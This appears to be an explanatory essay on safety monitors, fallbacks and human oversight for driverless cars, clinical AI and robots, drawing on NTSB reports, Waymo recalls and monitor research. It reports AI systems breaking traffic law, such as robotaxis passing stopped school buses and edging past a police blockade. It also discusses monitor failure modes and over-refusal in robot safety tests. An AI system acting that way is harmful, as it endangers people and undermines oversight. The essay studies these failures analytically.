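The check also has to be independent in practice. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that ordinary redundancy offers little protection against design faults that the duplicate components share. If the learned controller and the monitor use the same camera network, and it misses a cyclist, the monitor will approve a path that hits the cyclist. A monitor with its own radar might catch the error, although no check can distinguish situations that produce identical sensor readings.

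### Keeping the fallback within reach

A fallback is useful only if the system can still carry it out. While the car is behind the stalled van, the fallback is to stay there. Once the car is alongside the van in the opposite lane, braking could leave it facing oncoming traffic, so before the car pulls out, the monitor has to make sure the car will be able to return to its own lane.

Suppose the car takes five seconds to pass the van at 10 metres per second, and oncoming cars travel at no more than 20. The gap to an oncoming car closes by up to 30 metres every second, so the car needs at least 150 metres of clear road. If an oncoming driver is doing 30 metres per second, the car needs 200 metres. A car designed to allow for every possible speeding driver will rarely pass anything.

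Whatever number the designer picks becomes a rule, and like a traffic rule, it can fail to fit a situation. Suppose the van's handbrake fails while the driverless car is standing two metres behind it. With both speeds at zero, the RSS formula above requires a gap of less than 40 centimetres, because it assumes that the vehicle ahead won't reverse. The monitor wouldn't detect a problem as the van rolled back towards the car. RSS has other formulas, including one for vehicles approaching each other, but somebody has to recognise that this case needs one of them.

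A check can also leave open whether the car should pass the van. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing checks focus on whether the vehicle avoids collisions, stays on the drivable surface and can carry out its next manoeuvre, rather than on whether it can still complete its journey. A car that waits behind the van all day would pass such a check, and so would a car in California that crosses the double yellow line whenever the opposite lane is clear. The designer could add a rule about the line to the check, but would then have to write its exceptions, as in a rulebook, and every exception would make the check harder to verify.

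## The case for referring unusual decisions to a person

The fifth position is that a system should make routine decisions itself and refer unusual ones to a person. A driverless car behind a stalled van, for example, could ask someone what to do.

People understand context that nobody has put into a specification. Someone who sees a van driver setting out a warning triangle knows that the van won't move off soon, even if no rule mentions triangles. People can also answer questions about their decisions afterwards, and an employer, a regulator or a court can hold them to account.

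The answers people give aren't always reliable. Burton and colleagues point out in *Mind the Gaps* that doctors and nurses who explain how they chose a treatment may be rationalising after the event. People also need time to decide, so the system must still handle emergencies alone and, in other cases, be able to wait safely for an answer.

### Taking control, approving advice and answering questions

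A person in the driver's seat can take back control. With partial automation, such as Ford's hands-free BlueCruise, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road for hazards. With more advanced automation, drivers may stop watching but must be ready to resume driving when the car reaches the limits of its operational design domain.

A system can also recommend an action and do nothing until a person approves it, as with AI Clinician or the German rule that a Technical Supervisor must approve certain manoeuvres.

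*Remote assistance* is advice that a person gives a driverless vehicle from a distance. The vehicle keeps control of the driving and decides whether to use the advice.

| Arrangement | Example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Taking back control | A driver using BlueCruise | The car carries on, even towards a hazard it has missed |
| Approving advice | A doctor using AI Clinician | The patient stays on the present treatment |
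| Remote assistance | An agent answering a robotaxi's question | The car waits or finds the answer itself |

Some companies combine these arrangements. In letters published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Tesla says its remote staff can steer a stuck robotaxi at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

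### How a Waymo car asks for help

A Waymo car sends a request to a human agent when it meets something ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of task, such as checking whether a car is clean or suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent usually answers within seconds, but Waymo told Markey that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before the agent replies.

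The car can also refuse a suggestion. In one case Waymo describes, an agent proposed a route and the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to ride through.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars drive over four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 an hour. If an average request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents could answer up to 8,400 requests an hour, or about one for every three miles driven. The true number of requests may be far lower, but the staffing figures alone don't show how much the cars depend on people. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies Markey asked refused to say how often their staff intervene.

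Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing half its agents in the Philippines, where they hold Philippine driving licences rather than American ones, and worries about transmission delays. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 for those in the United States. A quarter of a second matters a great deal when steering a moving car, but much less when answering a question for a stopped one. The licences are a more serious concern, because an agent may need to know the rules where the car is driving to give a useful answer.

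### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, described a failure of remote assistance in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, signs that swing out from the side of the bus, were extended. Texas law requires drivers who approach such a bus to stop and stay stopped. The street has no central divider, so the law also applied to oncoming traffic.

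An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane next to the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

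The Waymo car did what the fifth position recommends. It stopped, identified what it was unsure about and asked a person, who gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers in the street did no better.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is more believable for a suggested path, which a car can reject if it detects a cyclist there, than for a fact that the car can't establish itself, because it has little to check the answer against. The Waymo car's sensors might still have kept it from hitting a child, but once it accepted the "No", it had no basis for determining that the law required it to wait.

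Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked an American licence or received outdated information over a slow connection. The agent worked in Michigan, which makes both explanations less likely. In its preliminary report, the NTSB did not describe what the agent saw or how long the agent took to answer, and it had not yet determined the probable cause.

### The recall and the incidents after it

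Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months, mostly for a different reason. On 22 September 2025, one came out of a side street in Atlanta, stopped at a school bus, and then drove round the front of it and along its left side while children were getting off. The federal safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation the next month (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

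Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes such incidents to a feature that keeps its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, the software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on to let it through. Waymo's remedy was to stop the software from prioritising making way over staying stopped.

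Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. By then the Austin school district had counted 19 incidents, and The Robot Report describes one in which a student was still in the road when the car went past. The district said five of the 19 happened in November, after Waymo had told it about a software update. Some of the cars involved may not have had the new software yet, because installation continued until 17 November.

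The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools during pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). The district then reported the 12 January incident and another, two days later, that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

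In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether Waymo's fix for school bus violations had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The review is not a finding against Waymo. The company says its cars have had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

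The lack of citations is encouraging, but a violation can be cited only if a person or camera catches it. The safety engineer Phil Koopman explains in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relies on people who happen to be watching.

NHTSA also wants to know what caused the later incidents. If the software misjudged the buses without input from an agent, Waymo needs to make it better at recognising when to wait. If agents gave it wrong information, as on 12 January, changing the order of its priorities would not have helped.

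### Checking the advice of AI Clinician

Unlike the agent in Michigan, a doctor using AI Clinician can examine the patient, knows the patient's history and makes the final decision.

Every four hours, the program sorts a sepsis patient into one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The lowest level of each is no dose, and the other four are ranges, so the nurse and doctors still have to choose the exact amount. About one in five of these patients die within 90 days. The program tends to recommend more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave.

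A doctor deciding whether to trust this advice would need evidence that following it saves lives. A trial would be ethically awkward, so the developers estimated the advice's effect from the records of past patients, an approach called *off-policy evaluation*.

A standard method gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the program would have done:

V = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> R<sub>i</sub> · Π<sub>t</sub> [ π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) / b(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) ]

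Here V is the estimated survival rate under the program and n is the number of patients. R<sub>i</sub> is 1 if patient i survived and 0 otherwise. For each time window t, π is the probability that the program would choose the dose a<sub>t</sub> that the patient received in state s<sub>t</sub>, and b is the probability that a doctor would choose it. The product runs over all of patient i's time windows.

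If the program always recommends a single dose for each state, a patient whose doctors chose differently even once has a weight of zero. If doctors agree with the program half the time, only one patient in 64 still counts after one day (six windows). After three days, only one in about 262,000 does, so the estimate depends on very few patients.

A larger database would reduce that problem, but it would not supply information that nobody recorded. Suppose 100 patients look the same in their records, but half are dehydrated and half are waterlogged. Doctors can tell them apart at the bedside, so they give fluid to the dehydrated patients, of whom 45 out of 50 survive, and vasopressors to the waterlogged ones, of whom 40 out of 50 survive. The records then show a survival rate of 90% with fluid and 80% with vasopressors, so a program that gives everyone fluid would get an estimated survival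 rate of 90%. But no doctor gave fluid to a waterlogged patient, and nobody knows how many of them it would kill.

Off-policy evaluation therefore can't show that the advice is safe, so the doctor has to judge each recommendation. Burton and colleagues argue that doctors who work out the dose themselves gain little from the program, but those who accept its dose without checking it are no longer treating it as an adviser. A doctor with 12 such patients would receive 72 recommendations a day, and checking each one for five minutes would take six hours.

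A doctor could check only the recommendations that look odd. This would save time and catch a wildly wrong dose. But it would miss errors that look plausible, and the doctor would be most likely to overrule the program when it had detected something the doctor had missed.

### Over-reliance on BlueCruise

A driver who has to take back control faces a harder version of this problem, because on a motorway they may have only seconds to notice an error. The NTSB (2026) investigated two fatal crashes in which Fords using BlueCruise ran into stationary vehicles. On 24 February 2024, one hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle of three lanes in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor the system braked or steered in the last moments before impact.

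The NTSB concluded in March 2026 that the drivers' over-reliance on the system contributed to both crashes. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation screen, according to findings quoted in Collision Repair Mag. The NTSB found that the Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was driving about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone.

Ford's system for monitoring drivers' attention was ineffective. It missed some glances away from the road, and it could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or a phone held up in front of it. Drivers using BlueCruise could also switch off automatic emergency braking and set the cruise control up to 20 miles per hour above the speed limit.

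The San Antonio crash is better evidence of over-reliance than the Philadelphia crash, since a drunk driver on a phone might have crashed in any car. The more often a system works without help, the less reason a driver has to keep watching, and the less prepared the driver is when it misses something. AI Clinician and remote assistance could have a similar effect, because a doctor or agent who has seen a hundred ordinary cases may not look closely at the next one.

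### The moral crumple zone and the liability sink

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

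*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related idea, the *liability sink*. This is an operator who takes the blame for what an AI system did, although other people built it and the operator may not understand it well. For example, a hospital might buy a program like AI Clinician, give its doctors no time to check the advice, and still treat each dose as the doctor's own decision.

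If this is right, it undermines one of the reasons for involving a person. Holding someone to account is fair only if they had enough control and knowledge to prevent the harm. An agent who has a few seconds to answer a question about a street they see only through a car's cameras has little of either. The company chose the wording of the question, the picture on the agent's screen and what the car would do with the answer.

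Waymo told Markey that when an agent makes a mistake, the company immediately withdraws the agent's certificate and requires retraining. That is a reasonable precaution, but it corrects only the agent. If the question was confusing or the picture unclear, the next agent may make the same mistake.

Some operators deserve the blame they receive. Newsday reports that prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and that the case had no trial date in March 2026. The driver chose to drink and speed. But the NTSB also found that Ford had contributed to the crash by letting drivers use BlueCruise at excessive speeds, and convicting the driver would not change that.

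### Better questions and more time

Supporters of human involvement can reply that these are design failures, and that a company can give its staff better questions, more time, more colleagues and better training.

Ryan and colleagues propose that engineers map everyone's responsibilities before a system goes into use. The engineers write each responsibility as "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", then look for tasks that nobody has, that two people have, or that someone might do too late. Ryan and colleagues tried the method on a fatal collision between an autonomous car and a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and on a program that predicts diabetes complications.

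Such a map might have exposed a gap in the Austin case. An agent who believes that the car will reject bad advice may answer less carefully, while the car relies on the agent for decisions it could not make itself, so each depends on the other to catch the error.

Waymo could also make it safer to ask an agent. A single "No" was enough to send the car past the bus, but the car could wait until it detects that the stop arms have folded, or until two agents agree on "No". Suppose agents wrongly answer "No" for one in 100 buses with active signals. Over 10,000 such buses, relying on one agent would lead to about 100 violations. Requiring two agents would reduce that to about one if their errors were independent, but about 50 would remain if half the errors came from pictures that would mislead anybody. Waiting for the arms to fold avoids this problem as long as the car can detect them, and the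 delay is usually short because children board quickly.

It is easy to give a person time to decide when the car has already stopped. Even so, Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as accuracy in handling requests, which could encourage them to hurry. Hospitals would have to pay for more of their doctors' time. Drivers can't be given more time, because a car at 70 miles per hour covers about 31 metres every second. For them, the NTSB recommended better monitoring of attention, federal performance standards and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding.

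The number of staff matters most when many cars need help at once, as may have happened on the night of the Presidio fireworks. If 700 cars asked for help at the same time and each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need five minutes to answer them all. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that it brings in more remote staff or reduces the number of cars available when the existing staff are too busy. A company that expects a crowd could take either step beforehand.

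Training is harder to assess. Waymo's agents practise on recordings of real events, pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that the programme followed the industry's best practice. The agent in Michigan still gave the wrong answer, but to estimate how often trained agents make mistakes, outsiders would need to know how many questions they answer and how many they get wrong. Senator Edward J. Markey's office says he plans a bill that would set standards for agents' qualifications and transmission delays and require companies to report on remote assistance.

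## Whether a system can recognise that its rules do not fit

A car can stop for a situation outside its specification, or ask a person about it, only if it has detected that the situation is unusual. A car with ranked rules has to detect the facts that trigger each exception, and a car that uses judgement has to detect that obeying a rule would do harm. Switching to a fallback, as Simplex does, requires the car to detect a little less, because the monitor checks positions and speeds rather than what a scene means. But the monitor also fails when the situation doesn't fit the model it relies on.

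If detection fails, the car continues to follow its ordinary rules. Detection succeeded in the case of the Waymo car in Austin, which stopped and sent a query about the school bus but then received the wrong answer.

Most research on this ability measures something slightly different, which is whether an input resembles the training data. Engineers call an input that doesn't resemble it *out-of-distribution*, and they call the search for such inputs *novelty detection*. This is only a partial substitute for recognising that a rule doesn't fit. A novelty detector might miss the stalled van, because vans, solid lines and ordinary streets are all common in the training data. The rule fits badly there only because this van isn't going to move. The detector might also flag a pedestrian in a lobster costume, which is novel, even though the rule against hitting pedestrians still fits perfectly well.

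### Measuring unfamiliarity

The simplest warning sign is low confidence. A classifier gives each possible label a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the highest probability is below a set threshold, the system treats the object as unrecognised.

This often fails because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. If a network gives an object a score of 12 for "pedestrian" and 5 for "road sign", the probability of a pedestrian is 99.9%. Scores of 8 and 1 give the same probability, although the evidence for either label is much weaker. An *energy score* also depends on how large the scores are. It uses the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which is about 12 for the first object and 8 for the second.

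Engineers can also train several networks on the same task and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Such an *ensemble* needs several times as much computing as one network, and networks that learned from the same data may make the same mistake. Engineers can use less computing by querying one model repeatedly. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026), researchers prompted a model five times to list the traffic objects in each picture and used a second model to check whether the answers were consistent, though this check would miss a mistake repeated in all five answers.

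A more direct approach measures how far a new image is from the training data. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the detector measures the distance between the new image's list and the closest lists from the training data. A robot can use this distance to decide whether to act, reason further or refuse the task. However, two images can be close by this measure and still differ in the one detail that matters, such as whether a school bus has its stop arm out.

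Another kind of monitor compares the car's surroundings with its operational design domain. If the domain excludes heavy rain, a rain sensor can show that the car has left it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, cites work on such monitors alongside energy scores and nearest neighbours. This check is easy to verify, but it misses surprises in permitted weather on a permitted street. The description of the domain may also be incomplete, because designers may underspecify the operating environment or not know it at all, as Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) point out in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*.

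### Asking a model whether a scene is dangerous

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, might come closer to detecting that a rule doesn't fit. They have learned from a lot of text about how the world works, so one might infer from a warning triangle that a van won't move for a while.

Developers often put language models into driving systems to handle these rare situations. However, *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, describes the detection of unfamiliar scenes as "underexplored". To save time, some systems use the language model only for scenes that seem difficult. This selection is in effect a guess about which scenes are unfamiliar, but the developers haven't checked it against any test of unfamiliarity. Methods for doing so exist, but current evaluations don't use them.

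In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, as safety monitors in a driving simulator. Neither model had extra training for the task. The researchers drew the car's planned path on its front-camera image and asked the model whether the path was safe. A path counted as dangerous if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision.

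When asked directly, the models missed most of the dangerous paths. Marques and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and set its alarm threshold using *conformal prediction*. In the basic form of this method, the engineer collects examples of dangerous paths, ranks them from highest to lowest by the classifier's danger rating, and sets the threshold low enough to catch a chosen share. With 856 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the rating of the 772nd example. The full method also gives more weight to past scenes that resemble the current one.

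| Monitor | Dangerous paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, asked directly | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos, asked directly | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen, one correction for safe and dangerous paths | 70.9% | 15.4% |
| Cosmos, one correction for safe and dangerous paths | 66.7% | 11.9% |
| Qwen, full method | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, full method | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The full method comes close to its 90% target but flags about half of the safe paths. Although about one in six images in this test showed a dangerous path, only about one in four of the Qwen monitor's alarms was correct.

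The 90% target is mathematically guaranteed only if the new scenes come from the same source as the examples. That condition is likely to fail in cases the rules don't cover. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have held in their experiment, though the detection rates stayed near the target. The test scenarios were not in the examples, but they came from the same three families: sudden braking, pedestrians on the road, and walls.

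A detector also has to raise the alarm early enough to be useful. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), on monitoring robots, therefore scores a monitor on how soon it detects a failure as well as on its false alarms. It counts a false alarm if the monitor fires at any point during a successful task, which is stricter than measuring the error rate per image. If errors were independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of images would interrupt 63% of successful tasks lasting 100 images.

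### Rare situations and false alarms

False alarms matter so much because uncovered cases are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is uncovered, and a detector catches 95% of these scenes while raising false alarms on 1% of the others. Both rates are far better than the simulated driving monitor's, but the detector would still raise about 105 false alarms for every uncovered scene it caught.

In a million scenes, the rules do not cover 100, and the detector catches 95 of those. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, about 0.9%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

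At the same rarity, only about one in 5,800 of the Qwen monitor's alarms would be real. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Marques and colleagues chose difficult scenarios, and ordinary roads should produce fewer false alarms.

If the car stopped at every alarm, it would stop 106 times for each uncovered case it caught. Whether it could ask a person instead depends on how often the detector runs. If a detector judged one scene for each mile that Waymo's fleet drives, it would raise about 40,000 alarms a week, which two agents working round the clock could answer at 30 seconds each. If it judged one scene per second in 3,000 moving cars, it would raise 30 alarms a second and keep 900 agents busy, far more than the 70 or so that Waymo has on duty. The cars would make fewer requests than alarms, because a shadow tends to trigger several alarms in a row and a car needs to ask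 only once.

A second detector could recheck everything the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, the pair would catch 90 of the 100 uncovered scenes and raise only about 100 false alarms, so nearly half the alarms would be real. But, as with two remote agents, shared mistakes would probably reduce the improvement.

### When two scenes look the same

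A better detector can reduce both kinds of error only if the sensors register some difference between the scenes. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for cases where the sensors barely register a difference.

Suppose that in one scene the van has stalled and the car can safely pass it. In the other, the van is waiting in a queue and is about to pull out, so passing is unsafe. Wan and colleagues show that, for any method of deciding when to pass,

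ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the tolerated chance of approving an unsafe action in the queue scene, and β is the chance of refusing to pass the stalled van when passing is safe. δ measures how well the sensors can distinguish the two scenes. It is the largest difference between the scenes in the probability of any sensor result, so it is 0 if the scenes produce identical readings and 1 if the scenes can always be told apart from the readings.

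If the tolerated error is 0.05 and δ is 0.1, the car may pass at most 5% of the time in the queue scene. Its decision depends on its sensor readings, and replacing the queue with a stalled van changes the probability of any result by at most ten percentage points. The car can therefore pass the van at most 15% of the time, so in at least 85% of cases it waits behind a van it could safely have passed. To pass the van 90% of the time with the same tolerated error, it would need a δ of at least 0.85.

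The limit also applies to a remote agent who sees only the car's camera images. The agent may still do better than the car's network, because the network might discard a useful detail, such as the van's driver walking away with a phone to his ear.

Watching for longer can help. For a standard model in which each sensor reading has its own random error, Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on δ that grows with the square root of the number of readings, so a limit of 0.1 for one reading becomes 0.5 for 25. A car that has already stopped behind the van has time to collect 25 readings, but one approaching a child at the kerb may have time for only a few. Extra readings don't help if the two scenes look identical from everywhere the car can go.

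Wan and colleagues stress that a system can still operate safely under this limit. Its designers can keep it away from places where the ambiguity arises, much as German law excludes some places from a driverless car's operating area. The system can also choose an action that is safe in both scenes, such as waiting a few metres back, or hand over to a verified fallback. None of these options requires it to work out which scene it is in, but it will sometimes wait unnecessarily.

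### Emergency scenes

American regulators have complained about failures by driverless vehicles when the sensors should have had plenty to detect. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

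NHTSA called this inability a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". "Functional insufficiency" is also a technical term in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. Hodge and colleagues explain that the standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. In effect, NHTSA placed emergency scenes among the known, unsafe scenarios, so a developer can no longer excuse a failure at one as unforeseen.

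This also makes detection easier. A company can collect thousands of pictures of fire engines and flares and train a detector for them, which it can't do for a situation nobody has imagined.

The letter is limited as evidence because NHTSA named no companies and gave no number of incidents, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) mentions one case from local news, in which a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to an apartment fire.

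A later incident shows more clearly how an ordinary rule can stop applying. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while it cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video of a driverless car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. Officers closed the gap, and the car resumed waiting with the other traffic.

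A car can usually drive through a gap like that, but here the police had closed it because they wanted everyone to wait. The video can't show whether the car classified the patrol cars as slow traffic, or detected a blockade but responded wrongly. A better detector would fix only the first error.

California's motor vehicle department then ordered Waymo to suspend its freeway service (Barmann, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, 2026). Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide and recalled its cars over how they handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where someone directs traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A passenger had described a similar failure in May, telling ABC7 that his Waymo drove through the cones of a construction zone on Highway 101 and then sped up (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car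 through construction zone*, 2026).

Developers can look for such situations before a car meets them. Hodge and colleagues built a system in which one language model invents test scenarios and another criticises them. The system runs the revised scenarios in a simulator, then either varies those that cause trouble or tries something new. Engineers can fix the resulting failures in advance, so the car no longer has to detect by itself that something is odd. But the search can find only what the models can describe and the simulator can reproduce, and a police officer's improvised hand signals may be hard to simulate.

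### Caution in a school zone

A rule may allow too much even when it applies and nothing in the scene is unusual. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 8:30 am, the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit her. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

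The car was well below the 25-mile-per-hour speed limit at that spot, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car's driving was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from a crossing guard. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its account in March.

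A novelty detector would have helped little here, because parents drop children off like this every school day. A map and a clock are enough to show that a car is near a school at drop-off time. If the car should have gone more slowly, its designers could have written that into the specification.

Suppose a car takes half a second to respond and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It stops in about 7.4 metres from 17 miles per hour and about 3.5 metres from 10 miles per hour. The NTSB's account doesn't give the car's distance from the girl when she came into view, so it doesn't show whether the lower speed would have prevented the collision.

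Driving 100 metres at the lower speed takes only about nine seconds longer. Nearly all such slowdowns would be unnecessary, just as nearly all of the detector's alarms were false, but the delay is short. A detector too unreliable to justify stopping the car or calling an agent may still justify slowing down. This works only where slowing is safe, which it may not be on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

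### Common-sense danger in robots

Household robots have fewer written rules. Nobody could list every object that a robot shouldn't hand to a toddler. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) uses the term *semantic safety* for the common-sense limits on what a robot should do around people.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series of benchmarks tests whether a system can recognise that its rules do not fit. The first version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tested "constitutions", plain-language rules of behaviour that developers put in a model's instructions. Automatically amending one machine-written constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%. This is some evidence that systems can help repair their own rules, though the repair happens before the robot is deployed.

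In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built the second version from American hospital injury reports. One scenario describes a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, judge how severe it would be, and predict whether a proposed action would help.

Three leading models of September 2025 identified the type of injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose the last moment at which an injury could be prevented, its choice was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos.

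The models did worst when they had to combine a picture with a stated limit of the robot's body, violating such limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. For example, a robot that could lift at most 20 kilograms had to point out the objects it could handle. So a model can be given a rule in plain English and still fail to recognise that it applies to an object in the picture.

Those models are now more than a year old, and in July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's actions and supervises the software that moves it. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report large gains in following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. The model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and let it resume once the area was clear. It also identified key moments in videos, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy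 and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error is acceptable for pouring coffee, but a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 1.4 metres in that time.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which comes closer than the earlier versions to testing whether a system can recognise that its rules don't fit. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the benchmark scores whether a model refuses tasks that break its operating limits, makes protective stops, keeps the robot from tasks that are infeasible or unlike its training, and asks a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

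Researchers outside Google DeepMind have tested newer models from several companies. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave four unsafe instructions to six models controlling robots. Four of the six, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. A robot that refused every instruction would get a perfect score on such a test, so researchers also need to measure how often robots refuse harmless instructions, such as cutting up a gingerbread man.

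## Whether systems with this freedom have fewer accidents

Recognising that a rule doesn't fit prevents an accident only if the system then does something safer than following the rule. According to the first position, it usually will, so cars with some freedom to depart from the rules should crash less often. Waymo's cars have some of this freedom and crash far less often than human drivers, but it is much harder to establish whether the freedom is part of the reason.

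### Waymo's cars and human drivers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, supported the work.

Comparing crash counts fairly was hard because federal rules during those years made companies report almost any contact between a driverless car and something else, while human drivers report far less. More than half of American crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They kept 64 of the 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars, including 39 they weren't sure about.

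Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over 50 million miles of driving, 68% fewer than the 4.06 per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. Both figures exclude motorways, where the driverless cars did not yet operate.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
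| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

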